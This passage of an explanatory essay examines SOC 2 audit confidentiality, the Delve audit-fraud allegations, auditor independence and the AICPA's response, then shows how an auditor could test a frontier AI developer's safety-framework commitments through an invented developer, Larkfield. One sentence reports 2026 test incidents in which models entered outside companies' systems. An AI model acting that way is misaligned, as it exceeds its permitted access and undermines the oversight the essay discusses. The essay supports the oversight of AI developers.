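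This is a strong argument against limiting a report on safety practices to the readers SOC 2 allows. Most members of the public wouldn't read a long technical report, and many who tried would misunderstand it, but researchers, journalists and legislators could read it on the public's behalf. A confidentiality agreement that limits the report's use to purchasing decisions excludes them.

The main argument for confidentiality is that it allows the auditor to see sensitive details and write them down. METR's report includes a network diagram and names the products METR uses for logins, passwords and managing devices. An attacker could use that list to send METR's staff a convincing fake message from their password manager. METR's is a Type I report, so it has no table of failed tests, but a frontier developer's Type II report could reveal which alarms on the model weights didn't go off. If the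 auditor also examined safeguards against misuse, her notes might describe ways to get around them.

Publication could also make the reports less informative. Companies volunteer for SOC 2 examinations and write the system descriptions themselves, so a company that expected bad publicity could define the system more narrowly, describe its controls more vaguely, or dispute every exception with the auditor.

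These are good reasons to withhold details, but not the auditor's conclusion. An auditor can inspect a network diagram in confidence even if her opinion will be public, just as auditors of listed companies see confidential contracts and still sign opinions that anyone can read. A statement that one of a developer's three releases lacked the required approval would embarrass the company but wouldn't help an attacker.

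### A public summary

SOC 3, the public version of the report, already offers a compromise. In one example on Google's website, Ernst & Young examined management's assertion that the controls over Google's cloud platform had worked for the 12 months to October 2019 (Google, 2019). According to Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3* page, the Azure report is publicly available. Google Cloud's *SOC 3* page also describes its report as public, though it tells customers to request a copy through the same system as the confidential SOC 2 report. OpenAI's product list and Anthropic's help article include SOC 2 but not SOC 3.

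A SOC 3 report is better than a badge on a website because it has a stated scope and an accountant's signature. But it omits the table of tests. A reader of a public report on Azure for the year to September 2024 would presumably have learned that the opinion was unqualified, but not what the three exceptions were, and would have had to trust the auditor's judgment that they weren't serious.

A more useful summary for a frontier developer would include the commitments the auditor used, the main activities outside the boundary, and one sentence on each exception. If an exception revealed a weakness that attackers could still exploit, the auditor could leave out the details until the developer had fixed it. A regulator or another qualified reader with no commercial tie to the developer could read the full report and check that the summary was fair. Developers would lose some confidentiality,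 but outsiders would learn much more.

Which commitments the developer makes would still matter more than how much detail the report gives. If the developer commits only to protecting its customers' data, the woman in the example would learn almost nothing about her own risk, even from a complete public report.

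## Auditor independence and the Delve allegations

Readers of a SOC 2 report can't repeat the auditor's tests. They have to trust that the auditor did the tests and reported the results accurately, even if the company paying for the audit would have preferred a different result. In March 2026, an anonymous author claimed that hundreds of companies held untrustworthy reports because Delve, a software vendor, had written the auditors' conclusions. Delve denies this allegation.

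### Independence in fact and in appearance

An auditor is independent in fact if nothing compromises her judgment, and independent in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider would have no reason to suspect that anything does. If she finds that nine of 25 software changes had no approval and calls this a minor problem because she wants to keep the client, she has lost her independence in fact. If she judges the nine changes fairly but her husband owns shares in the AI company, she lacks independence in appearance. The profession requires both because readers can't directly observe her judgment, though they can find out about her circumstances.

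An auditor may accept payment from the company she examines, as auditors of financial statements do, but this puts pressure on her to issue a clean report. The AI company chooses the auditor, wants a clean report soon because a large customer is waiting for it, and can hire a different auditor the next year. The company's insurer would benefit from a stricter auditor but has no say in the choice.

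An accounting firm can usually withstand the pressure because it has many clients. If a firm has 300 clients of similar size and loses one over a qualified opinion, it loses a third of one percent of its income, which is probably less than its reputation for honest work is worth.

Vendors of compliance software can change this calculation. According to the Journal of Accountancy, there are now dozens of them, and they dominate online search results for SOC 2 services. They can't sign reports, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, to examine their customers. If 240 of the firm's 300 clients came from one vendor, an auditor who annoyed that vendor would risk 80 percent of the firm's income. The vendor may also have promised those clients a quick and easy result, and its software often prepares the evidence the auditor has to question.

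Vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more efficient, and even their critics in the profession like pulling evidence directly from a client's systems. Those critics also have a commercial interest. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* warns about new entrants that sell SOC reports "at high discounts", and KPMG competes with them. A low price doesn't show that an auditor skipped tests, but a price can be too low to cover the hours that the tests take.

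### The accusations and Delve's answer

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve. The company quickly reached a valuation of $300 million and joined the startup accelerator Y Combinator, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

The accusations come from DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), an article whose anonymous author claims to work for a former Delve customer. In December 2025, someone emailed several hundred Delve customers that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was publicly accessible. Kaushik told customers that the exposure was due to human error, that the links led to drafts, and that their final reports were valid. The author and employees of other customers then analyzed copies of the files.

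They counted 494 SOC 2 drafts, of which 259 were Type II. One sentence about endpoint security appeared in 493 of the 494. All the Type II drafts contained the same tests and results. Some drafts already included the auditor's opinion and test results before the customer had filled in the description of its business. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the allegation that drafts rated controls as effective even though evidence about access reviews, logging or incident response was missing.

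DeepDelver also describes buying from Delve. The price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during the negotiation, and Delve included an ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if Delve had spent the whole $6,000 on the penetration test, it could have paid only $30 an hour. The author says the company received an automated scan instead. Delve's platform then offered minutes of a board meeting, with the agenda already written and blanks for the date, and the author's company adopted them although the meeting had never happened. The author also alleges that Delve recorded training and background checks as complete for employees who had undergone neither.

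Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* rejects the central accusations. Delve says it only organizes evidence, and licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports. Customers can use an auditor from Delve's network or bring their own.

| Allegation | Delve's answer | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the test results before anyone had tested anything | Auditors provide the templates, and overlap is normal because companies adopt standard controls | Edit histories of the drafts, compared with the dates of the auditors' tests |
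| Auditors signed without checking | Independent auditors test the controls before they issue final reports | The auditors' own records of their tests |
| Delve supplied fake evidence | It supplies templates that customers must review and correct | Customers' records, such as calendars for the days of supposed board meetings |
| The audit firms are Indian "certification mills" behind American fronts | They are established, accredited firms that other vendors use too | License records, and the names and qualifications of the people who did the work |

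### What the leaked drafts can prove

The figure of 493 out of 494 is weaker evidence than it seems. The shared sentence comes from the system description, which the company is responsible for and a vendor may help write. If the sentence is untrue of a particular company, management has approved a false description and the auditor should have objected. But the repetition alone doesn't show that the sentence is untrue. The spreadsheet also contained test entries and repeated attempts, so there were probably fewer than 494 companies. The matching opinion letters aren't suspicious either, because unqualified opinions follow a standard wording everywhere.

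The identical test results are much harder to explain. In every Type II draft, one result states that no customer had left during the period, so the auditor couldn't test whether the company deletes departing customers' data. Another states that there had been no significant changes among key personnel. Even if 98 percent of companies go three months without losing a customer, the chance that 250 unrelated companies would all do so is about 0.6 percent, so these sentences were almost certainly standard text and not findings. On security, Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* similarly argues that "zero incidents" across dozens of organizations should at least arouse curiosity.

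Delve describes its process as follows: auditors get access to the evidence, customers get a draft report to edit, and auditors "next" test the controls and issue the final report. If the leaked drafts are genuine and Delve followed this order, the drafts contained test results before the auditors had tested the controls.

This still doesn't prove fraud. An auditor could start with a form that already contains the most common results, test the controls, and correct whatever is wrong. This would be risky, because leaving a sentence alone takes no effort, but the signed report could be accurate. The important question is therefore whether the auditors corrected the drafts.

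DeepDelver shows draft and final reports for two companies, finds that each pair differs only in the auditor's digital signature, and says the same is true of all the other companies in the spreadsheet, but two examples don't establish that. A better test would be to look for customers that publicly announced a new chief technology officer during the audit period, then check whether their signed reports still state that no key people had changed. A few reports with that error would show that the auditors had signed statements that were easy to disprove.

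The drafts also can't show what an auditor did before signing. She may have tested every control and found that the standard results were right. The attestation standards require her to document her tests, but outsiders don't have those records.

The drafts also can't show that Delve's customers had poor security. Scape, one of those customers, says in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* that its controls exist and run independently of Delve. That may well be true, but a company that needs a SOC 2 report to convince others of its security can't easily ask them to take its word when the report is in doubt. Scape recognized this and ordered a new review by another auditor.

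Kaushik has attacked the author's motives. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* quotes him as saying that a malicious actor bought Delve's service under false pretenses, took internal data and started a smear campaign. Delve also called some of the claims fabricated. The author's honesty matters a great deal for claims that rest mainly on the author's account, such as the one about background checks, but less for the wording of the drafts, since anyone can search the files the author published.

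By the author's own account, the customer was also at fault, because its managers knew that the policies they adopted were inaccurate and kept quiet when the software gave false answers to a buyer's security questions. Management is responsible for its assertion even if a vendor supplies the text. For example, a template for board minutes does harm only if someone signs it without holding the meeting.

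### What the audit firms said

The author names five audit firms. Accorp supposedly signed most of the SOC 2 reports and Gradient most of the ISO 27001 certificates. The author also accuses Accorian and Glocert of joining the scheme, on thinner evidence. The case against Accorian rests mainly on an unsigned draft with Accorian's name on the cover and Accorp's license number inside. This could be an error in Delve's software that Accorian never saw.

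The author treats the fifth firm, Prescient, as a victim. Prescient's report on one Delve customer contained tests and conclusions specific to that customer, although the description still included Delve's standard text. If this is right, an auditor could do genuine testing with material from Delve and still overlook false statements in the description.

*The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026), an article by DevelopmentCorporate, a consultancy that sells advice on such matters, reports a response only from Accorp, which denied any affiliation with Delve. But Scape said Accorp was performing its current audit. Both statements can be true if Accorp meant only that it had no ownership tie or formal partnership with Delve. Even without such ties, an accounting firm can depend on a vendor for most of its clients.

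The consultancy also describes a recording that a Delve employee allegedly leaked in late March. In it, Kaushik asks a colleague, "Does Accorp actually look at our platform at all?" The consultancy considers this unambiguous proof that he knew. If the recording is genuine, it suggests that he doubted the audits and sold them anyway, but it doesn't establish whether Accorp looked at the evidence.

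Much of the author's case against the firms concerns their location, but a licensed American firm may use staff in India, as many large firms do. The question is whether a qualified accountant planned and supervised the work and took responsibility for it. The low price is more worrying. The author says a director of Gradient offered a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate together for less than $2,000, which would pay for fewer than 20 hours of work at $100 an hour.

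### Y Combinator, LiteLLM and the authorities

Y Combinator publicly supported Kaushik's denial on March 27, according to DevelopmentCorporate. By early April it had parted ways with Delve and, according to Infinity Compliance, removed the company from its directory. An accelerator can drop a company to protect its own reputation, so the split is only weak evidence that the accusations are true.

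Kaushik apologized to customers in early April, saying that Delve had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard. He still denied the main allegations. Delve offered free repeat audits and penetration tests, promised to label its templates more clearly, and moved its conversations with auditors into channels that customers can read.

A repeat audit is the most useful of these if the new auditors design their own tests, but Delve would still introduce them to the customer. Delve also described the new auditors as "AICPA-accredited", although the AICPA doesn't accredit audit firms, which are licensed by state boards.

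The AI software company LiteLLM stopped using Delve and replaced it. Simplify's *Delve Technologies*, a company profile on a jobs site, includes an April 1 news item that attributes the decision to a malware incident and the growing allegations. Dholakia doesn't mention Delve in his short announcement, *LiteLLM + Vanta*. He says LiteLLM will work with Vanta, another compliance software vendor, and is also looking for independent auditors.

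The malware incident doesn't show that LiteLLM's earlier report was false, because a company with sound controls can still suffer an attack. LiteLLM sensibly treated the choice of an auditor as a separate decision from the choice of software. The change left customers with less reason to rely on the old report and nothing to replace it until the new examination was complete.

It is unclear whether any regulator, court or licensing board had acted against Delve or the audit firms by December 2026. CertPro, a vendor in the same market, said on an undated page that no regulator had publicly reached a conclusion. *ABD, 22 yaşındaki Selin'i konuşuyor! Türkiye'nin gururu olmuştu, soruşturma başlatıldı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, claimed in March that the US Justice Department had opened an investigation, but it named no source. Licensing boards often keep complaints confidential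 until they bring charges, so the absence of a public announcement would be weak evidence that the firms had done nothing wrong.

### The AICPA's response

The profession had noticed the problem before the Delve article appeared. In the February issue of the Journal of Accountancy, Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said you could compare any five reports from some firms and find them identical except for the client's logo. The Journal article advises companies to check an audit firm's size, qualifications and peer review results before hiring it. It also reports that the AICPA was considering a "SOC Quality Center", which could give participating firms a badge of quality.

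In April the AICPA explained how its ethics code applies to these vendors. The guidance, in Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, identifies arrangements that may threaten an auditor's independence:

- The auditor gets a large share of her clients from one vendor or has an exclusive relationship with it.
- The vendor sells the examination as part of a package and sets the auditor's fee.
- The vendor sets a fixed deadline without regard to how much evidence the auditor needs.
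- The vendor has a contractual right to watch the audit work or sit in on her talks with the client.

Other contract terms can prevent an auditor from following the attestation standards. For example, a promise not to disparage the vendor could stop her from telling a client that the vendor's software had missed something important. A requirement to pay the vendor for access to evidence could have a similar effect.

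The guidance doesn't forbid auditors to work with vendors. An auditor has to identify the threats, decide whether they are significant, and reduce them to an acceptable level. If she can't, she has to decline or withdraw from the engagement. A vendor can itself count as a responsible party under the standards, depending on what it does and what the examination covers. If it does, the auditor has to be independent of the vendor as well as the client.

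These rules would cover much of what the Delve article alleges, but someone has to find the violations. The main way to find them is peer review, in which one accounting firm inspects a sample of another's attestation work, normally every three years. Scape had pointed out that Accorp was peer-reviewed. If the allegations against Accorp are true, its reviewers either missed the problem or did their review too early to find it.

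In May, the AICPA told peer reviewers to ask how a firm uses vendors' software, whether its timelines are reasonable, and whether it adapts each engagement to the client, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If the answers point to a higher risk, the reviewer may select several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners. The reviewer then compares the reports with each other and with those of earlier years.

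The leaked drafts show why it makes sense to compare several reports. One draft's statement that a small company lost no customers in three months is believable, but finding the same sentence in five drafts would give a reviewer good reason to examine the working papers. If half of such companies lose at least one customer in three months, the chance that all five lost none is about 3 percent.

Some similarities between engagements are innocent, because a firm may have a standard sample size for a given type of control, so the guidance focuses on areas where the auditor must use judgment about a particular client. If a firm uses identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across clients and ignores each client's own risks, the engagements are "nonconforming", meaning that they don't follow professional standards in all material respects. The firm may then receive a worse peer review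 result and have to change its quality management or pay for an outside review of completed work.

AICPA staff also planned, from June 1, to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews and help them select engagements. In some cases a specialist checks the reviewer's conclusions. This extra oversight is useful because the firm under review normally chooses and pays its reviewer, so peer review has a milder form of the independence problem it addresses.

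Comparing the text of reports will probably become less effective, because a vendor could use a language model to word each report differently without changing the testing. Reviewers would then have to compare the underlying evidence, such as which tickets the auditor opened and when.

In 2026, the AICPA also proposed revisions to its standards for examinations and reviews, separate from the draft trust services criteria it published in October. It is unclear whether it had adopted the revised standards by December. The existing standards already require an independent auditor to gather enough evidence for her conclusions, so an auditor who signs untested results is violating them.

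### Applying these remedies to frontier developers

Peer reviewers can compare SOC 2 reports because there are thousands of them. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a reviewer of reports on their safety practices has no large group of ordinary cases for comparison. Suppose one firm examines three developers and writes three very similar reports. The auditor may have copied them, or the developers may face the same risks and have borrowed each other's policies. If the reports are very different, this might only reflect differences between the developers.

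A reviewer can't repeat all the tests of a SOC 2 audit firm with 300 clients, but she could check an audit of an AI developer in much more depth. If an auditor examined three release decisions at one developer, a second auditor could go back to the original records and examine all three again. The cost would be small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, although the developer would have to show its secrets to another outside firm.

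The small number of developers makes independence harder, even when no software vendor is involved. If an evaluator has five clients of equal size, losing one costs it 20 percent of its income. It may also need that developer's cooperation for its other work, since it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. This dependence is much like that of the accounting firm that gets most of its clients from one vendor.

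Developers could pay for audits through a common fund, and someone other than the developer could choose the auditor. Auditors would then have less reason to please the companies they examine, though they might still want jobs there or early access to the companies' next models. The fund would also give a lot of influence to whoever ran it.

There are also few qualified evaluators without ties to developers. People who know how to test frontier models have often worked for a developer, collaborated with one or received free access to its models. A large accounting firm is used to judging evidence about controls, but it may advise its clients on how to install the same developer's products. Under the ethics code, an auditor with serious conflicts would have to decline the work, but if every competent firm did so, nobody could do it. A more realistic minimum is for evaluators to disclose their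 fees, the share of their income that comes from each developer, and any free access or recent employment. Readers could then judge for themselves, though evaluators would often still not appear fully independent.

The AICPA's advice about contracts is easier to apply to AI evaluations. A developer that plans to launch a model in two weeks might allow too little time for the tests, limit which logs the evaluator can see, or forbid her to criticize it in public. These terms closely resemble those in the April guidance. An evaluator can refuse them whether or not she has a license, and she can publish the terms she accepted.

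### What licensing, peer review and liability add

A licensed accountant risks professional discipline as well as the loss of a client. The sanctions in the Delaware Code's *Disciplinary sanctions* (2025) begin with a letter of reprimand and censure. In California, according to a legal document of the California Board of Accountancy, the board can permanently restrict an accountant's practice after a hearing, and it can still investigate an accountant who gives up her license. NASBA, the association of state accountancy boards, notes in *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies* that conduct that leads to enforcement action by a federal body, such as the tax authority, can also be grounds for action by the accountant's home board.

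An unregulated AI evaluator has nothing comparable to lose. If it signed off on tests it hadn't done, it might lose its reputation and clients, but the same people could start another firm. Proposals for registries and oversight bodies for AI auditors are meant to fill part of this gap.

Licensing doesn't prevent misconduct. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the licensed accounting firm BF Borgers had deliberately and systematically failed to follow auditing standards. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) describes how the firm fraudulently issued reports claiming that it had followed them. These were audits of public companies, and such audits receive much closer oversight than SOC 2 examinations. Sanctions may deter some firms and remove others from the market, but often only after many clients and readers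 have relied on their reports.

Peer review adds regular access to the auditor's working papers. A customer who suspects that the auditor never opened the 25 tickets can't demand to see her notes, but a peer reviewer can. AI evaluators could agree to inspect each other's work without waiting for a law, but they would first need common standards to judge it against. The field is so small that the reviewers would probably also be competitors or former colleagues of the people they review, or both.

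Liability is the least clear-cut of the three. Unlicensed evaluators, like accountants, can be sued for fraud or breach of contract. The main difference is that a court can measure an accountant's work against detailed professional standards, whereas an evaluator who followed a method she invented can more easily argue that she did what she promised. But contracts may cap the damages an accountant owes, and people outside a report's intended readership often can't recover anything.

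An accountant's license doesn't make her competent to examine an AI developer, because she didn't have to know how to test a language model to get it. She could hire specialists to do the technical work and sign the report herself, so that a licensed accountant would be responsible for the opinion. But she would have to consider the specialists' ties to the developer as well as her own, and she would need to know enough about AI to notice if their tests were poor.

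## What an attestation could show about a developer's safety framework

An accountant can examine whether a company closes former employees' accounts on time, so perhaps she can also examine whether a frontier developer follows its own safety framework. The argument goes like this:

1. Safety frameworks contain commitments.
2. Many of these commitments describe procedures.
3. People who follow the procedures leave records.
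4. An outsider can test the records against criteria.
5. So an attestation can show whether a developer did what it said it would do.

An attestation would support only a modest conclusion about a developer's safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance, which means following the framework, from adequacy, which means that the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. A developer could comply perfectly with a framework that does little for safety. An auditor may be unable to establish even compliance, depending on how the developer worded its commitments.

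### What the frameworks promise

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks included safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development.

An auditor would therefore have plenty of material to examine, but not every statement in a framework is a commitment. xAI describes procedures that it "may utilize", so it could use none of them without breaking a commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Anthropic does commit to reporting whether it meets them, so an auditor could object if it failed to report a missed goal, but not simply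 because it missed one.

The commitments also vary in how easily an auditor could test them. The Anthropic examples below come from version 3.4 of its policy, and METR collected the other two.

| Developer | Commitment or threshold | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months | Compare the publication dates |
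| Anthropic | Share the full report with at least 200 employees | Count the people who received it |
| Anthropic | Notify the board "promptly" of confirmed violations that involve a material safety risk | Little, until someone sets a number of days |
| OpenAI | Hold back highly capable models until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Little, until someone defines "sufficiently" |
| Microsoft | Rate a model as high-risk if it gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert developing a new weapon | Little, until someone defines "meaningful" |

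Some deadlines start only when the developer makes a judgment. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analyzed. An auditor can check whether Anthropic published within 30 days of that determination. But if Anthropic never makes the determination, the deadline never starts, and the auditor would have to judge whether Anthropic should have made it.

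### Records and ways of testing them

When a large company runs a procedure, it almost always leaves evidence. Homewood and colleagues sort this evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organization charts and board minutes, show how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include process documents and approval emails. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and message threads, show how people actually work. Technical sources include system logs and the results of model tests.

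The records may still be incomplete. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may tell a reviewer less than they know, or move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no trace. Companies also delete records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample audit finding in which a developer had deleted the logs of an incident under its ordinary retention rule before anyone investigated. A framework that an auditor will examine should therefore specify which records the company must keep and for how long.

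The auditor also needs criteria, and Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to get them from a framework. The easiest is to grade the developer on the text as it stands. One commitment they mention is to "solicit internal and external feedback" on a report about a model's capabilities. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a developer that made one phone call to a friendly professor had complied.

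The second way is to turn each commitment into controls, as in a SOC 2 report. For the objective of keeping a developer's safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release, Homewood and colleagues list five possible controls, including two named employees who monitor the safety case and a quarterly review of threats. A reviewer can answer yes or no for each control. The developer could still pass all five with an outdated safety case if the monitors missed something important.

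Finally, a reviewer can grade the maturity of each process on a scale from improvised to excellent. The grades could help a developer improve, but Homewood and colleagues think grading probably goes beyond a compliance review, which needs only one passing level.

Anthropic's own experience suggests that compliance checks can find real departures. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) published four shortfalls from the first year of its policy:

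- It had finished its latest round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced some placeholder tasks in its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage arguably required.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step.
- It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy.

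An outside auditor with the test plans and dates could probably have found all four. The auditor would have found it much harder to confirm Anthropic's judgment that they posed minimal risk.

### Five commitments at an invented developer

Suppose a frontier developer called Larkfield releases three major models in a year and hires an auditor to examine five commitments in its framework. The middle column below gives wording common in public statements. The last column gives Larkfield's wording, which is also the auditor's criterion.

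| Subject | Vague version | Larkfield's version |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | We test models thoroughly before release. | Before anyone outside the company can use a model with new weights, we complete every test on our published list, on the exact version we release. |
| Access to weights | We limit access to those who need it. | At most 40 people may be eligible for access to complete model weights. Each use needs a colleague's approval and ends after eight hours. |
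| Sign-off | Senior leaders review major releases. | The chief safety officer approves each release in writing, after she receives the final test report and before the release. |
| Incidents | We report serious incidents promptly. | We notify the board within 72 hours after any employee first records an event that meets one of four published definitions. |
| Residual risk | Residual risk is acceptable. | Residual risk is acceptable. |

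For the **capability tests**, the control is a release system that blocks any model without a matching test report. The auditor collects the release log, the test reports and the model files. In one especially useful test, suggested by Gomez and colleagues, she can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model's files, a short code that changes if even one weight changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the released model. If all three pairs match and the dates show that testing came before release, she could sign this sentence: "Larkfield completed every listed test on the released version of each of its three models before release."

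Without the words "new weights", Larkfield could call a much more capable model a minor update and skip the tests. If the published list specifies that testers must let the model reason step by step and make several attempts, the auditor can check whether they did, but she still wouldn't know whether the tests could have revealed a dangerous ability.

For **access to weights**, Larkfield could adopt controls that Anthropic described in its 2024 plans, such as temporary access that requires a hardware security device, a stated reason and an employee's approval. The evidence is the permission settings, the log of changes to them, and the record of each approved use. The auditor first needs a complete list of everywhere Larkfield stores weights, including its training clusters. She then counts how many people were eligible for access on each day of the year, traces a sample of 60 uses to their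 approvals, and tries to open the files from an account that shouldn't have access.

The auditor might write, "On every day of the period, at most 40 people were eligible for access to the weights in the four storage systems described, and a colleague had approved each of the 60 uses we sampled." She should also look for accounts belonging to software, including AI models, because a limit on the number of people doesn't cover them.

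The **sign-off** is simple to examine. The release system requires the chief safety officer's electronic signature. For each release, the auditor compares when the officer received the final test report, when she signed, and when the public got access. Suppose an engineer used an emergency override to launch the second model at 11 a.m., and the officer signed at 4 p.m. She had read the report the night before and says she had already agreed by phone.

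The auditor would then have to write: "The chief safety officer approved two of the three releases as required. She signed the approval for the third release five hours after it went out." Because there were so few releases and no other control would have stopped the launch, the auditor should probably qualify her opinion. Most readers would care more about the override than about the five-hour delay.

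She can also check whether the approval made any difference. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for documented cases where the framework stopped or changed a decision, and for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. A record without refusals doesn't prove that the officer approves everything, because Larkfield may have fixed problems before asking for approval. But readers should know if a tester objected in writing and nobody answered.

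For **incidents**, the control is a ticket system that starts a 72-hour clock and alerts the board's secretary. If the year's file contains nine incidents, the auditor can check all nine against the notices the board received. Incidents missing from the file are harder to find. She could sample the security alerts that staff closed as harmless and judge each against the four definitions. She might then write, "Larkfield notified the board of all nine recorded incidents within 72 hours. None of the 60 closed alerts we sampled met the definition of an incident."

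The deadline runs from the time an employee records the event, because a developer cannot report an event it has not noticed. In the misconfigured tests of 2026, models entered outside companies' systems months before some of the developers found out. A developer in that position could still meet a 72-hour deadline, so the framework also needs a commitment on how often staff search the test records.

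### Why nobody could sign the fifth sentence

The control for Larkfield's commitment on **residual risk** is a procedure in which specialists write a risk assessment, colleagues criticize it and the chief safety officer decides whether the risk is acceptable. The procedure leaves plenty of evidence, including drafts, objections and test results. The auditor can check that the specialists covered every risk listed in the framework and that the officer received the objections before deciding. She could then sign a statement that "Larkfield followed its procedure for assessing residual risk, and its management concluded that the risk was acceptable."

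An auditor couldn't sign the statement "the residual risk is acceptable", because there is no agreed criterion for "acceptable". Developers use different criteria. According to Homewood and colleagues, some define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released. Anthropic promises to explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and the final decision is made by its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. A model could easily meet one of these standards and fail the other.

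If Larkfield set a numerical limit on risk, the auditor would know what to measure, but she couldn't measure it. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that one of its models helps someone carry out an attack that kills more than a thousand people. Two competent experts might read the same evidence and estimate 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. It would take a very long time to learn from experience who was right. Even if the true risk were 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, the chance of ten years without such an attack would be about 99 percent.

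It would also be unclear who gets to choose the number. An accountant has no special authority to decide how much risk Larkfield may impose on strangers.

A narrower threshold would be easier to examine. Gomez and colleagues mention limits on "uplift", meaning how much a model improves someone's ability to do something dangerous. For example, Larkfield could promise not to release a model if, in a specified experiment, the completion rate for a set of laboratory tasks is more than 10 percentage points higher among novices with the model than among novices with a search engine. An auditor could check the design, the results and the decision that followed. She still couldn't say why the limit should be 10 points rather than 5, or how the experiment relates to a real attack, but she wouldn't need to if governments or a broad group of experts agreed on such a threshold.

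Until then, experts can give an opinion on the risk, and readers can treat it as an opinion. Anthropic provides for procedural reviews and expert opinions separately. About once a year, it will commission a third party to review whether it followed its policy. This review covers the main procedural commitments, "not substantive outcomes". When a risk report covers models that could automate AI research and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must also ask outside experts to comment on the report publicly. Their comments must include whether they disagree with its main claims. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request an external review, though that review may be private.

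The procedural review closely resembles the examination of Larkfield's first four commitments. But Anthropic's policy doesn't define the "main" commitments or the level of assurance, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result. The rules for the expert review are much more detailed, even though Anthropic calls that review an experiment.

An auditor examining Larkfield should exclude the fifth commitment from her opinion and say so in her letter. If the first page of the report stated only that Larkfield had complied with its safety framework, many readers would assume that an independent party had found the risk acceptable.

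### How deep a review should go

Homewood and colleagues offer developers three packages for a compliance review, which they expect companies to mix.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | The same, with an AI evaluation firm | The same, with specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
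| Criteria | The framework's text | A light set of controls | A full set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the developer failed | No delay | It delays some actions until it has fixed a few key areas | It delays some actions until it has fixed more of them |
| Timing | When the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

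At Larkfield, a minimalist reviewer would see board minutes recording three approved releases and would probably never learn that one signature came late. The more ambitious reviewer would read the approval emails and could notice the late signature. Only the comprehensive reviewer would have the files to check whether Larkfield released the same models it had tested.

Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the first two packages in their first review. The minimalist package may be a reasonable internal rehearsal, but outsiders would learn almost nothing from it. Homewood and colleagues compare announcing only that a review took place to the way technology companies advertise SOC 2, but those companies' customers can at least ask for the report.

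The proposed combination of an accounting firm and an evaluation firm makes sense. In the paper's comparison of six kinds of reviewer, large accounting firms score high on compliance work and handling secrets but low on AI expertise, while evaluation firms score high on AI expertise but low on compliance work. Checking Larkfield's release times requires no AI expertise, but checking whether testers used the required techniques does.

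The delays have no equivalent in SOC 2, where a company with an adverse opinion may go on selling its service. They could be the most valuable part of the proposal, because a developer that has to postpone a release will take a finding seriously. But in one version, the developer may decide which findings it agrees with before it delays anything. This would largely defeat the purpose, since a developer is most likely to dispute the expensive findings. It would be better for the board or an outside expert to settle disagreements.

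Annual reviews are also a poor fit for release decisions. Homewood and colleagues mention reviews triggered by events such as a planned release, and note that companies would resist them because they could cause delays. Employees tend to behave better when they expect a reviewer. That improvement may not last after an annual review, but a review before each release would prompt it when the developer is deciding whether to release.

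Outside reviewers also create a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A reviewer can confirm that two model files match without taking a copy of either, by watching Larkfield compute a short code from each file on its premises and leaving with only the two codes.

### Internal audit

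A developer could instead give most of this work to internal auditors, who test a company's controls and report to its board rather than to the managers they examine. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance on developers' compliance with their safety frameworks, and proposed internal audit as a way to provide it.

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether tests and safeguards work. At the system level, they look at access controls, monitoring and incident response. At the governance level, they ask who makes decisions and whether anyone can override them. Governance audits cost the least and stay valid longest, but they can miss what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit reporting company, which had documented procedures for managing its risks but left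 known weaknesses in its systems unfixed until attackers exploited them in 2017.

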